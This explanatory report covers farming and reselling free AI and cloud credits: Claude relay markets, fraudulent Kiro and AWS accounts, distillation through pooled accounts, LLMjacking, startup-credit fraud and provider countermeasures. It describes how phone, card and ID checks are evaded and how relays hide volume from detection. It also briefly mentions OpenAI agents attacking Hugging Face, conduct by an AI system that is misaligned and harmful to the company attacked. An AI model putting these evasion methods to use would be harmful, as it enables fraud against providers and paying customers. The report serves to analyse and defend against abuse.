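*How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) follows one kind of account through this chain. The accounts give access to Kiro, an Amazon coding tool whose free tier includes Claude. Farmers create them in bulk, and relay operators pool them and sell the access as ordinary access to Claude. In the Chinese-language channels that Dekker watched, these accounts came up a few hundred times a month in spring 2026, but by the middle of the summer the monthly count had reached the tens of thousands.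 Sales may have grown less than mentions, because a busy seller can post the same advertisement many times.

The market now has many features of a normal retail business. In *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* (Vectoral, July 2026), Matt Lenhard found price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes. The ten busiest relays he tracks receive a combined 3.6 million visits a month, though not every visit leads to a sale. One directory of relays runs a daily lottery for access keys and lets entrants check cryptographically that the draw was fair.

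Smaller resellers look for customers on English-language forums. Okta found one that explained its business on its website. It bought AWS accounts that came with the $100 sign-up credit and routed customers' requests through them. The credit can pay for Claude through Amazon's model service. A configuration mistake revealed that the reseller had 881 users, 872 of them active. Another reseller, also with fewer than 1,000 users, attributed its low prices to startup credits.

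### What buyers pay

Relays often quote prices as a multiple of the official rate, so 1× is what Anthropic charges. Dekker reports that Kiro accounts sold at 0.06×. Qian found access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price, but the usual rate was one yuan per dollar's worth of tokens. A yuan is worth about 14 US cents, so the usual discount was about 86%.

The lowest price Lenhard reports is 425 yuan (about $60) for a package with $3,333 of Anthropic credit, or just under two cents per dollar of credit. Vectoral mistakenly converts this to "roughly $0.13 of usage per $1 spent". The 0.13 is the number of yuan paid for each dollar of usage.

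| Source | Offer | Price per $1 of official usage |
|---|---|---|
| Qian, May 2026 | Claude at the usual relay rate | about 14 cents |
| Qian, May 2026 | Claude at the cheapest relays | 5 to 10 cents |
| Vectoral, July 2026 | One package on a price-comparison site | about 2 cents |
| Okta, 2026 | Claude through pooled AWS credits | 5 to 15 cents |
| Dekker, November 2026 | Claude through pooled Kiro accounts | 6 cents |

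Buyers at these prices may not get the model they pay for. A relay can send a request to a cheaper model and label the answer as Claude's, and the customer has no sure way to tell. Qian cites researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, who audited 17 relays and found that such swaps were widespread. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real model. A customer who pays a tenth of the price of Anthropic's best model gets no discount if the relay delivers a model that costs a tenth as much to run.

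Relays can also use up more tokens than a direct connection. Providers normally charge much less for text that a model has just processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. A relay that keeps switching accounts loses that discount, so its customers pay the full rate each time the model processes the same text.

Even with these losses, a free account is worth far more to a reseller than the two cents a month a miner could make from one on GitHub. According to Qian, farmers collect the $5 API credit that Anthropic gives new accounts, and at 10% of the official price that credit sells for 50 cents. A $100 AWS credit sells for $5 to $15. The farmer gets only part of the sale price because the relay operator takes a share. But a sign-up check that adds a few cents to the cost of an account would have made low-end mining unprofitable, while it makes little difference to someone selling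 a $100 credit.

If each of the 872 active users that Okta counted consumed $100 of Claude a month at official prices, the reseller would need 872 new accounts a month, or about 29 a day. Charging 10% of the official price, it would take in around $8,700 a month. At its peak rate, PURPLEURCHIN created 872 GitHub accounts in three to five hours.

Relays also make a spending limit less effective, even when the agent stays within it, because they lower the price p in the formula R = S/p + F. An agent with $50 to spend gets $50 of Claude usage from Anthropic, but about $500 worth from a relay that charges 10% of the official price and more than $800 worth from one that charges 6%. An owner who set the limit with official prices in mind would see nothing odd in the total spent.

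### Where the supply comes from

Nobody has measured how much of the relays' supply comes from free credits. Qian lists farmed credits alongside unused allowances that people resell, discounts meant for companies and universities, and subscriptions that several customers share. Some accounts also come from stolen cards, but Qian found their share "difficult to verify". Lenhard adds customers who use a service and then have their bank reverse the payment, prepaid cards that don't hold enough to cover the bill, and companies' support chatbots, which a relay can use for free answers if the chatbots aren't restricted to support questions.

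Shared subscriptions are probably important because of how providers price them. Anthropic's most expensive individual plan costs a flat $200 a month, and a heavy user can get far more tokens from it than $200 would buy at the per-token rate. A relay that resells at 10% of that rate recovers its $200 once customers have used tokens worth $2,000 at the full rate. This supply is cheap, but someone's card is still charged the $200.

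The prices also suggest that relays cannot rely on small free credits alone. To deliver the $3,333 package that Lenhard found for $60, a relay would need 667 accounts with a $5 credit each, and would earn nine cents per account. With $100 credits, it would need only 34 accounts and earn nearly $1.80 per account. A relay could hardly buy verified accounts for nine cents each, so if it delivered the real model at all, it probably used larger credits, shared subscriptions or theft.

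Stolen access keys differ from farmed credits in that their use appears on the victim's bill, and a single key can be worth more than thousands of free accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) described cases, investigated by its sister team Mandiant, in which thieves used companies' keys and cloud accounts to run models. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some victims. It would take 10,000 accounts with a $100 credit to match the largest of these. Some thieves pass the access to operators known as "LLM Mixers", who combine and resell it much as relays do. Sysdig had already called this kind of theft "the new cryptomining", and Google expects criminals to put it ahead of mining on hijacked machines.

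### Copying models through farmed accounts

Some buyers want the answers as training material. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, stores its answers along with any reasoning it shows, and trains another model to imitate them. This takes far more requests than one free account allows, and Anthropic would probably notice that volume coming from a single customer. Spreading the requests across a pool of accounts gets around the limit and hides the volume.

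Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a single proxy network behind such copying had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, as Qian recounts. In April, the White House accused Chinese organisations of running "industrial-scale" campaigns through tens of thousands of accounts. Qian does not dispute that copying happens, but thinks Anthropic and the White House are wrong to treat the networks as something a few AI laboratories built for that purpose. According to Qian, the same kind of relay serves a much larger group of people who just want to use Claude. If so, the 20,000 accounts may reflect the size of a relay's business more than the amount of copying that went through it.

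The accounts were not necessarily free, since "fraudulent" means that somebody opened them under false pretences. If each had come with a $5 credit, the network would have received $100,000 of free use, the amount that thieves spent in a day in Mandiant's worst cases. A serious attempt to copy a leading model would probably have needed paid or stolen access as well.

Relay operators can also collect training material without sending any prompts of their own, because every request and answer passes through their servers. When customers are programmers, the records contain real engineering problems, the model's step-by-step work and signs of whether the solution was accepted. Dekker found sellers who promised access suitable for distillation, and some who offered bulk records of other people's use. Qian reports that collections of answers from Claude Opus 4.6 circulate openly with no clear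 origin, but nobody has shown that relay operators sell their records systematically.

Several Chinese developers gave a simpler explanation, that cheap access attracts customers and the profit comes from the records. If they are right, a relay can sell access for less than it pays for its accounts, so the lowest prices in this market do not show how cheaply anyone can farm accounts.

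## How large are startup and research credits, and how have they been abused?

Promotional credits are the largest sums of free compute on offer, and one successful fraud can be worth as much as thousands of trials. A single $200,000 startup grant from AWS, for example, could supply 60 packages of Claude credit like the $3,333 one that Vectoral found on sale. Promotional credits are harder to get than trials, because most of the biggest grants require an investor or another partner to vouch for the applicant.

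### What the programmes offer

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft run the main startup programmes. Most of the figures below come from AWS's *Apply for Activate Credits*, Google Cloud's *Our AI program is built to accelerate AI Startups* and Microsoft's guide for new members.

| Programme | Maximum credit | Duration | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Activate, self-funded | $5,000 | Set for each award | No partner needed |
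| AWS Activate, through a partner | $200,000 | Set for each award | An investor, accelerator or similar body |
| Google Cloud, no venture funding | $2,000 | One year | No partner needed |
| Google Cloud, through an accelerator | $25,000 to start | Two years | The accelerator |
| Google Cloud, venture-funded | $200,000, or $350,000 for AI startups | Two years | A known investor |
| Microsoft for Startups | $150,000, or $200,000 with an investor's backing | Up to four years for the standard offer | An investor, for the larger sum |

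Few startups can simply collect the maximum. AWS gives self-funded startups $1,000 and lets only some of them reach $5,000 over time. Google Cloud's second-year credit covers 20% of what a startup uses, up to $100,000, so collecting the full amount requires using $500,000 of services and paying $400,000 of it. Someone who never means to pay can therefore get at most $250,000 of Google's $350,000, all in the first year.

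Microsoft releases its credit in stages. According to its June 2026 guide, founders get $1,000 for verifying their identity, and $5,000 once Microsoft confirms that the startup is a registered legal entity. Later increases depend on how many Azure services the startup uses over about 60 days, and the last one also requires roughly $3,000 of usage a month. InnMind's *Microsoft for Startups*, a listing on a site that collects offers for founders, put the first stage at $200 in October, so it has apparently shrunk. Startups with an investor's code skip most of these stages, and Microsoft says most of them begin with $100,000.

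The programmes also differ in which AI models they cover. AWS credits can pay for Claude and other companies' models through Bedrock, Amazon's model service. Google Cloud's credits cover Google's own models but not those of other companies. Anthropic also has a startup programme, which Okta says is worth $25,000 to $100,000.

A few grants are larger. Under AWS's 2024 *Generative AI Accelerator Terms and Conditions*, each startup accepted into the programme could receive up to $1 million.

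### Students and researchers

Student credits are much smaller than startup credits. Spendbase's *Free Azure Credits*, a guide by a company that helps businesses find such offers, lists $100 for verified students, valid for 12 months with no card required. An ordinary Azure trial gives $200 but lasts only 30 days. Pretending to be a student is therefore worth about as much as opening one more trial account.

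The size of a research credit award depends on the project. AWS restricts these credits to academic research and research-focused projects, and they expire after a year. AWS may award less than a researcher asks for, for example to fund a small first version of the work, so someone has to assess the proposal as well as the applicant's identity.

AI companies also give model access directly to researchers they know. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the investigators took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free API credits, and estimates that they spent roughly $400,000 of them. They used AI agents for much of the analysis, which covered more than a thousand very long transcripts.

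An account farmer would need 80,000 accounts with a $5 credit each to match that $400,000. One user opened slightly more than that, 86,000, at a single AI company on Stripe's network. METR needed only OpenAI's agreement to get its credits, and the three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, so there was little doubt about who was using the credits or why.

A spending limit can miss credits like these without anybody breaking a rule. An agent with access to a startup's AWS account could spend $200,000 of credit on eligible services before AWS charged a card.

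### Who checks the applicant

AWS leaves much of the checking to partners it calls Activate Providers. Each has an ID code that its startups enter when they apply. AWS requires these partners to verify that a startup is affiliated with them, reject fraudulent applicants and keep the code private. If a partner fails to do this, AWS can withdraw access to credits for all of its startups, including honest ones.

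Microsoft gives similar codes to investors. In its guidance, Microsoft tells them not to post the codes in public forums and explains that each code usually expires and has a limit based on the size of the investor's portfolio. A leaked code could therefore do only limited damage.

Google Cloud does more of the checking itself. It asks applicants for links to public evidence of their startup's investments, according to its applicant page *Questions?*, and most tiers require funding from a known investor. The applicant's email address must match the company's website. Google also screens for AI-generated websites and may reject an application if it finds a lot of AI-generated text or images. Most applicants hear back within a week.

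Some of this review is automatic. Applicants to AWS Activate who give a website address allow AWS to collect public information from the site with software. Microsoft automatically raises a startup's credit when the startup reaches the next stage. A startup advances by using Azure steadily, which it can do without a real product or any customers.

Being "affiliated" with an AWS partner doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked closely at a startup's business. An investor who has put money into a company has presumably studied it. But InnMind tells founders that its members can apply for AWS credits with its provider ID, and joining a website is a much weaker connection than taking an investment. This may be within AWS's rules, since AWS approves its partners and can still reject any application.

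### Is one grant worth more than many trials?

For someone who plans to resell the access, a rough estimate of the return on a false application is

expected profit = q × r × C − k

where q is the chance of approval, r is the resale price per dollar of credit, C is the size of the grant and k is the cost of preparing the application. Relays have sold Claude for about 10 cents per dollar of official usage, so a $200,000 AWS grant would bring in about $20,000. If inventing a convincing company cost $1,000, the fraud would pay on average with a success rate above 5%.

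Matching the $200,000 grant takes 2,000 trial credits of $100 each. But an account farmer can automate trial sign-ups, while a startup application requires a plausible history and often the backing of a real investor known to Google, which is much harder to fake than an email address.

A $200,000 grant is also riskier to hold than 2,000 trial accounts with $100 each, because the farmer loses all the remaining credit if AWS closes a single account. If the 872 active users of the reseller Okta found each used $100 of Claude a month, they would use up the grant in just over two months. AWS would have that long to notice that a young startup's account was handling a great many unrelated requests.

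Such traffic does not prove fraud, because a real startup that sells a chatbot built on Claude also spends its credits answering strangers' questions. AWS forbids startups from passing Activate credits on to end customers, but a chatbot company and a relay could look similar from outside, especially if the chatbot adds little to the underlying model.

### Reselling credits

AWS customers may not sell, license, rent or transfer promotional credits. Credits become void if someone sells them or if AWS decides that the customer opened the account solely to get them. Customers must repay any credits they used in violation of the terms. Google Cloud bars startups from sharing, splitting or reselling credits and removes those that do. Microsoft's terms for sponsored Azure accounts ban mining and let Microsoft ask customers to document how they use the service. They also exclude prepaid and virtual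 cards, which would rule out the kind owners often give to agents. These terms don't mention resale, but Microsoft's general customer agreement also applies.

People have tried to sell their credits. In *Selling $100k AWS credits* (2020), a post on the forum Indie Hackers, a graduate of an expensive master's programme offered $100,000 of AWS credit that had come as a perk of the degree. The graduate had no use for it and hoped to recover some of the tuition. When another user pointed out that AWS bans such sales, the graduate offered the whole account instead, and others replied that this was also banned. An identity check would not prevent this kind of resale, because the seller seems to have been entitled to the credit. The thread contains no evidence that a sale took place.

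In 2020, someone selling cloud credit had to find a company that wanted ordinary cloud services and would trust an account belonging to a stranger. Now a relay can split the same credit among hundreds of customers who never see the account.

The best evidence that this happens comes from the reseller in Okta's investigation that attributed its low prices to startup credit. The source of its access is unclear, though. A sample answer in the reseller's documentation contained an identifier that pointed to Google's cloud, but none of the answers in Okta's own test had it. Google Cloud's startup credits don't cover other companies' models, so under the current terms they could not have paid for Claude. AWS's or Anthropic's startup credits would fit the claim better. The reseller may also have been using stolen access and claimed startup credit because it sounded more respectable.

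Okta notified AWS and Google Cloud of apparent abuse of their startup programmes by this reseller and similar services. It reports no reply from either company, and neither has published a count of fraudulent startup applications or of credits cancelled because of resale.

### Invented companies

The evidence that people invent companies to qualify for startup credits is mostly indirect. AWS tells its partners to reject fraudulent applicants, and Google screens for AI-generated websites, which suggests it has received some. These rules show what the providers are worried about, but not how many fake startups apply or how many are approved.

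Runbear, a company whose product runs on AI models, reported that it won about $1,000 of AI credits at a hackathon and lost nearly all of them to trial abuse by the end of one weekend. A few days earlier, it had stopped asking trial users for a card. Somebody then posted a link to the trial in an online community as a source of AI credits to farm, and sign-ups rose to about 30 times their normal level. Some of the new users had made up business identities to get past basic checks.

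Runbear's monitoring bot detected the odd sign-ups and summarised the evidence for staff, but it could not block anyone. The loss was trivial compared with others in this report, and the description of it comes from Runbear itself. Still, the farmers used up a promotional credit without applying for one. Runbear had got the credit through a hackathon, with whatever selection that involved, and then in effect offered it to anyone who could fill in its trial form.

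### Prosecutions over unpaid bills

Two American prosecutions resemble this kind of fraud, but both concern unpaid bills. The better documented case is that of Charles Parks, a Nebraska man who called himself CP3O. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York reported his sentence in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025). Between January and August 2021, Parks obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud providers and used it to mine nearly $1 million worth of cryptocurrency.

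Parks registered many accounts under various names and through two companies, one called MultiMillionaire LLC. He told one provider that he was building an online training company that would serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed. The office's earlier statement, *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), explains that he persuaded the providers to give him higher levels of service and deferred billing, and deflected their questions as the unpaid balances grew. Neither statement mentions promotional credits.

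The prosecutors did not name the providers. DCD, a data-centre trade publication, reports that the indictment describes one company based in Seattle, which lost $2.5 million, and another in Redmond, Washington, which lost more than $969,000. These are almost certainly Amazon and Microsoft.

Parks earned about 28 cents for every dollar of computing he used, roughly 200 times the return that Sysdig estimated for mining on free GitHub accounts. Coin prices were high in 2021, and one of the currencies he mined was Ether, which was then well suited to mining on graphics processors. The higher service levels probably gave him access to machines that a free account would not have offered. His unpaid bills were also ten times Google Cloud's largest startup offer, so a single grant could not have covered them.

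In a 2022 YouTube video, Parks boasted that he had spent ten days writing a mining script and then hadn't worked for the rest of the year. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz.

In the older and larger case, US authorities charged Matthew Ho, a Singaporean, with 14 counts over more than $5 million of unpaid cloud use at AWS and Google Cloud, according to The Next Web's *Alleged $5M cryptocurrency fraud made this guy one of AWS’ biggest clients* (2019). Ho allegedly posed as a Californian games developer and used stolen identities and credit cards. If the charges are accurate, a false business identity was enough to get a very large amount of credit in the ordinary sense, where the provider supplies the service first and expects payment later.

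## How do providers fight back, and how well does it work?

Providers often close farmed accounts, but the farmers open new ones, as cryptocurrency miners on Docker did in 2021. To do better, a provider has to make each new account harder to create or less useful. It can check people when they sign up, limit what new users may run, look for accounts that belong to the same person, or stop offering free computing.

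### Checks at sign-up

The least demanding check is to email the user a link to click. This shows little more than that someone can read the inbox, because disposable email services supply practically unlimited addresses. Stripe recommends comparing new addresses with shared lists of these services and checking how old the addresses are. Castle, which sells bot detection, warns against blocking all free email providers, because many genuine customers use them.

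Requiring a code sent by text message is a stronger check than requiring an email address. Stripe considers verified phone numbers "significantly more difficult and more expensive" to collect in bulk than email addresses, though it gives no prices. But people can still get them. Castle looked at messages sent to temporary phone numbers and found verification codes for Mistral AI, Poe, Claude and OpenAI.

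Phone checks also cost the provider money, because it pays for each message. Some fraudsters earn money by triggering as many messages as they can. One of Castle's customers, which offers an AI image generator, received more than 3,500 malicious registration attempts in two weeks, and a company that texted a code for each attempt would have to pay for all of those messages.

In 2021, several continuous integration (CI) companies began asking users for payment cards. In May, GitLab (2021) began requiring new free users to enter a valid card before running jobs on its machines. It placed a one-dollar authorisation on the card but didn't charge it. A week later, it extended the requirement to trial users. Users who ran jobs on their own machines didn't need a card.

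Shukron reports in *A Policy Change To Prevent Abuse on JFrog Cloud* that JFrog, which sells tools for building and distributing software, introduced a card check for its free CI service in August. Travis CI did the same in October. Both companies blamed mining, as GitLab had, and Travis CI acknowledged that checking cards would not completely stop the abuse.

A card check relies on the bank having already identified its customer. It works less well with prepaid and virtual cards, which may be nearly empty. Providers can often recognise these cards, but honest people use them too.

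### Photo ID

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Qian describes Claude as the first major consumer AI platform to check identity this strictly. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may see the request when they try certain capabilities or during routine checks. They need the physical document; Anthropic rejects scans, photocopies and digital licences. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

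Anthropic intends its photo ID checks to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations, so farming of free credits is at most one of its targets. Stripe says identity checks normally establish whether an identity is real, but don't reveal whether the same person signed up last week under another name. To prevent farming, a provider therefore also has to limit how many accounts one document can open. Anthropic's page doesn't mention such a limit.

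Fake documents are also becoming more common. Stripe reports that fraudulent identities made up 2.5% of account verifications worldwide in 2024, more than double the share in 2021.

### Limits on what a new account can run

A provider can also limit what farmers get from an account, as Google Cloud does by excluding GPUs from its trial accounts. Stripe advises AI companies to unlock their most expensive features gradually, as a new user confirms an email address, completes a profile and starts to behave like an ordinary customer.

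Small quotas have a similar effect. Travis CI's *The new pricing model for travis-ci.com* (2020) announced that non-paying users with only public projects would get a one-time allotment of 10,000 credits, enough for about 1,000 minutes on Linux. Open-source developers could apply for more, and Travis CI would decide case by case.

GitLab's quota for new public projects, introduced in July 2021, was much looser at 50,000 minutes. A miner running one job nonstop could not have used it up even in a 31-day month, which has 44,640 minutes. The quota did restrain people who ran many jobs at once, as most serious miners did.

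Some of GitLab's earlier limits had not worked properly. The fixes it listed in May 2021 included stopping jobs when an account ran out of minutes, ending the running jobs of users whom staff blocked, and preventing blocked users' scheduled jobs from starting. Before these fixes, a banned miner's jobs could apparently keep running.

Capping the number of requests is a crude way to limit use of AI models, because a 100-token answer counts the same as an agent's task that takes 100,000 tokens. Pan, who makes this comparison in *Free Tier Abuse Economics*, suggests scoring each request by what it costs to answer and capping each account's daily total.

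CI companies also had to deal with strangers who started jobs in other people's projects by submitting pull requests. In April 2021, GitHub began holding first-time contributors' jobs until a maintainer had reviewed the change and approved the jobs. Any later edit to the change needed a new approval. GitHub also began penalizing the account that had submitted the mining code. Previously, maintainers had risked being blocked for mining they had nothing to do with.

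This closed one route, but miners could still run jobs in their own projects, as PURPLEURCHIN did the following year. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) extended the idea by automatically holding any malicious-looking job in a public project until someone approves it. This time the purpose was to stop attackers with stolen logins from stealing more logins. The change probably does little to stop mining on farmed accounts, because the person who approves the job may be the miner.

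### Watching accounts in use

Providers can spot much abuse only by looking at many accounts together. A new user who quickly uses up a free allowance may just be enthusiastic. Stripe gives the example of a referral code that brings in 50 sign-ups in a day from the same group of devices, which is harder to explain innocently. Providers link accounts through payment details, internet addresses and browser fingerprints. A browser fingerprint combines dozens of small details, such as the time zone and installed fonts, into a label that often stays the same when someone opens another account.

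A few months after GitLab introduced its card check, mining on its free tier was rising again. *Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse*, a public internal engineering proposal from September 2021, says the check had helped, but some dedicated miners seemed to be using one card to validate many accounts. GitLab could not link these accounts because it kept no record of which card had validated each one.

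The proposal was to store a few card details that would not identify the cardholder, such as the last four digits, the card type and the time of validation. This needed one engineer for about a month. Steve Manzuik of GitLab's security team wanted to automatically block every account linked to a bad card, which would force miners "to change tactics and be less automated".

A card's last four digits and type cannot identify it with certainty. Four digits allow only 10,000 combinations, so among 100,000 honest cardholders about ten would share each ending. Card type narrows the match slightly. A match between two accounts is therefore almost no evidence that they share a card, but 200 accounts validated with the same ending in one afternoon would be strong evidence.

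Relays make it harder for AI companies to link accounts. Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across accounts and conversations, and Qian reports that it exposed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. But the accounts behind a relay carry unrelated requests from many customers, and someone with a harmful project can split it into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts.

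Detection may also come too late. Singh (2026) argues in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free* that companies have to catch abusers at sign-up, before they use any tokens, because the user has moved on by the time a payment fails. Singh is an executive at Stripe, which sells sign-up screening, but the concern is reasonable when an agent can use up a trial within minutes.

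A provider knows least about a user at sign-up. Stripe's guide says an abuser typically looks just like a legitimate newcomer at that point. A small first allowance is a sensible compromise because it lets the provider see how someone behaves while risking only a few dollars, before it offers more. Stripe also suggests a hard cap with an automatic pause, for example when an account makes all 500 of its trial requests in four minutes.

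### Withdrawing the offer

Several providers decided that their free offers were no longer worth protecting from abuse. In June 2021, Docker gave users 11 days' notice that it would end free automated builds, which it had offered for seven years. It promised to exempt members of its open-source programme.

Heroku went further, announcing in August 2022 that it would stop offering free plans on 28 November. It said its product, engineering and security teams were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of those plans. Unit 42 later counted more than 100,000 farmed Heroku accounts, which makes that claim plausible. Heroku also wanted to concentrate on business customers, so abuse may not have been the only reason.

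AI companies have cut their free offers for more mixed reasons. In December 2025, Google reduced free use of one of its Gemini Flash models from 250 requests a day to 20. Users complained on its developer forum in a thread titled *Do they really think we wouldn't notice a 92% free tier quota?* Google replied that it needed the computing to meet demand for its newer models, and told developers to regard the free tier as "highly unstable and not likely to persist". In another thread, *Is Gemini-2.5-pro disabled for free-tier?*, Google gave the same reason for cutting free access to a larger model, and said it had meant to offer that access for only one weekend.

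Google blamed abuse for a cut to its paid service. In *Issue with Gemini Paid Tier 1 quota*, a customer reported that the limit had dropped from 4,000 requests a minute to 360, and Google's reply cited "ongoing, large-scale fraud and abuse". Paid accounts can appeal to abusers because even the lowest paid tier has much higher limits than the free one, and Google may never collect the money if the card is stolen or empty.

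On 10 April 2026, GitHub stopped new free trials of the Pro plan for Copilot, its AI coding tool, because of "a significant rise in abuse" (GitHub, 2026). Three days later, it ended the existing trials too. On 20 April, it also paused new sign-ups for its student plan and two paid plans, but said this was to protect service quality for existing customers (GitHub, 2026). The basic free plan stayed open. In June, GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026) announced that the paid and student plans were coming back, but did not mention the trials.

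| Date | Provider | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GitLab | Smaller free CI allowance | "Usage", as quoted by LayerCI |
| November 2020 | Travis CI | One-off allotment for public projects | Mining and other abuse |
| April 2021 | GitHub | Approval for first-time contributors' jobs | Mining |
| May 2021 | GitLab | Card required for free CI | Mining |
| June 2021 | Docker | Free automated builds ended | Mining |
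| August 2021 | JFrog | Card required for free CI | Mining |
| October 2021 | Travis CI | Card required for new trials | Mining |
| November 2022 | Heroku | Free plans ended | Fraud and abuse |
| December 2025 | Google | Free Gemini limits cut | Demand for newer models |
| April 2026 | GitHub | Copilot Pro trials paused | Abuse of trials |
| April 2026 | GitHub | New student and paid Copilot sign-ups paused | Service quality |

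Withdrawn AI offers are therefore weaker evidence of abuse than withdrawn CI offers. When paying customers want more AI computing than a company has, it has enough reason to cut the free tier even if every free user is honest. Pan gives a similar explanation for why Chutes, a company that runs AI models for others, closed its free tier in February 2026.

### When does farming stop paying?

GitLab did not expect to stop all abuse, only to make it "more difficult and expensive", and Castle describes the goal in much the same way. Farming stops being profitable when

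c > v

where c is the cost of creating one account and v is what that account is worth to the farmer. (The earlier formula for mining profits called this account cost a, and used c for the cost of computing, which is zero on a free account.)

Whether abuse is profitable depends on what an account costs and earns the abuser, not on what the provider loses. Adding three cents to the miners' cost for each account would have made the mining that Sysdig described unprofitable and saved GitHub $15 an account. Resellers are harder to deter because an account is worth far more to them, even when they sell access at a tenth of the official price.

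The cost c depends heavily on how often a farmer can reuse an identity. If an identity costs f and can open k accounts, each account costs f/k plus the cost of filling in the forms. Qian reports that Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their irises, attracted a black market in which scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. We can use $30 as an example value for f, though paying someone to pass Anthropic's ID check might cost more or less.

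| Account | Value to the farmer (v) | Accounts a $30 identity must open to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Free GitHub account used for mining | $0.02 a month | 1,500, if each lasts a month |
| $5 Claude credit | $0.50 | 60 |
| $100 AWS credit | $5 to $15 | 2 to 6 |
| $200,000 startup grant | about $20,000 | 1 |

Requiring a photo ID that can verify only one account would end the farming of $5 credits, and even of $100 credits. If the same ID can verify 100 accounts, it costs 30 cents per account and farming either credit is profitable again. Reuse is probably also why GitLab's card check lost some of its effect within months, since a card that may have cost something to get would cost very little per account when used for many.

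Rejected sign-ups also raise the farmer's cost per account. If a provider turns away nine out of ten sign-ups and each attempt uses up a phone number, the farmer pays for ten numbers to get one account. The provider can also lower v by closing accounts early. Closing an account after it has spent $10 of a $100 credit reduces its resale value to about $1.

For startup grants, any plausible price for an identity is far below v. The main protection is an investor or reviewer who knows the applicant.

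Travis CI's experience suggests how low c can be with only basic checks. Its 2021 trial gave new users about 1,000 Linux minutes. At the rate LayerCI reported for a Monero miner on a rival service that year, those minutes would have earned about six cents. Miners still used the trial so much that Travis CI started asking for cards. Unless they were mining something more lucrative, an account must have cost them less than six cents to create.

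### Did the abusers stop or move?

None of these providers has published a careful before-and-after count of abuse. GitLab's report that its card check helped for a while is the best direct evidence of success, but the proposal gives no figures. Stripe blocked 550,000 trials, but many of them may have come from the same people, and some of the people blocked presumably got in later or went elsewhere.

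Miners turned away by one CI provider may have moved to its competitors, but the order of the providers' restrictions alone is weak evidence that they did. GitLab cut its free allowance in September 2020, Travis CI followed two months later, and by the next summer GitHub, Docker and JFrog had all acted against miners. Coin prices rose steeply until the spring of 2021, which would have attracted miners to every free service at once. The campaign that Aqua Security caught also started builds at several companies at the same time, so some miners had no need to move.

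Most of PURPLEURCHIN's known accounts were on Heroku, which had announced that its free plans would end on 28 November 2022. The group's GitHub sign-ups peaked that month, and it may have been replacing the capacity it was about to lose. But Sysdig had exposed the operation in late October, which could also have changed the group's plans.

Something similar may have happened with Claude. Anthropic began checking IDs in April 2026, and Dekker found that mentions of farmed Kiro accounts surged within a few months. People sign up for Kiro with Amazon, so a stricter check at Anthropic would make Kiro accounts more attractive to relays. But Kiro's free allowance might have drawn the farmers anyway.

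Some abusers probably switch to stolen accounts. Pan puts the price of a stolen login for an AI service at around $30 on underground forums, though this figure comes from a personal blog and is only a rough guide. If an account farmer had to pay $30 for an identity to collect a $5 credit, they would do better to buy a stolen account with somebody else's card attached. This would reduce abuse of the provider's free tier but put its paying customers at greater risk.

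### Does each check create a market?

Qian argues that every control Anthropic has added has led people to sell ways around it. Phone checks created demand for foreign numbers, card checks for foreign cards, and photo ID checks for forged documents and real people willing to be verified. Qian compares this with China's internet controls, which made selling tools to bypass them a thriving business. In this view, blocking rarely stops determined users but raises the price of access, which rewards anyone who can offer it for less.

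The evidence is good for the phone and card markets but thinner for photo ID. Qian's description of agents who travel to Africa and Latin America to recruit people for verification rests on informal conversations and desk research, and the documented case involves Worldcoin, not Anthropic.

A check can still deter farmers when there is a market for evading it, because the farmer has to pay the seller. If an identity costs $30 and opens only one account, someone farming $5 credits loses money on every account, however well the market works. Qian's argument is stronger for buyers who will pay for access itself, such as a company in China that cannot buy Claude directly, because for them v can be far more than the value of a free credit.

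The market also harms people who never used the AI service. Someone who sells a face scan for a few dollars may later find it attached to a fraudulent bank account, and may be held responsible for it. Providers don't suffer that harm, so they have little reason to consider it when they choose a check.

### What do honest users lose?

Jeff Geerling, an open-source developer, had connected more than 200 projects to Travis CI over eight years. In October 2020 he moved the last 120 or so to its newer site, and on 2 November he noticed that none of his builds were working. He had run out of credits before he learned of the pricing change, he writes in *Travis CI's new pricing plan threw a wrench*. His credits covered 1,000 minutes, or about eight minutes for each of the 120 projects.

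GitHub's approval rule took up maintainers' time. In *GitHub actions restrictions*, a 2021 discussion among developers of SciPy, a scientific software library, one participant said clicking through every pull request was tiring for large projects and complained that GitHub was shifting the work onto maintainers. A proposal to require approval only for changes to sensitive files would have saved some of that work, though the same participant doubted it would block all malicious code. GitHub (2021) gave maintainers more control over the rule that July.

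Photo ID checks take time and also require users to share identity documents. TechRadar reported that some users feared Anthropic would keep their documents or use them for other purposes. Anthropic says that Persona, the company that runs the checks, holds the images, and that Anthropic looks at them only when it needs to, such as during an appeal. It also says it doesn't train its models on them.

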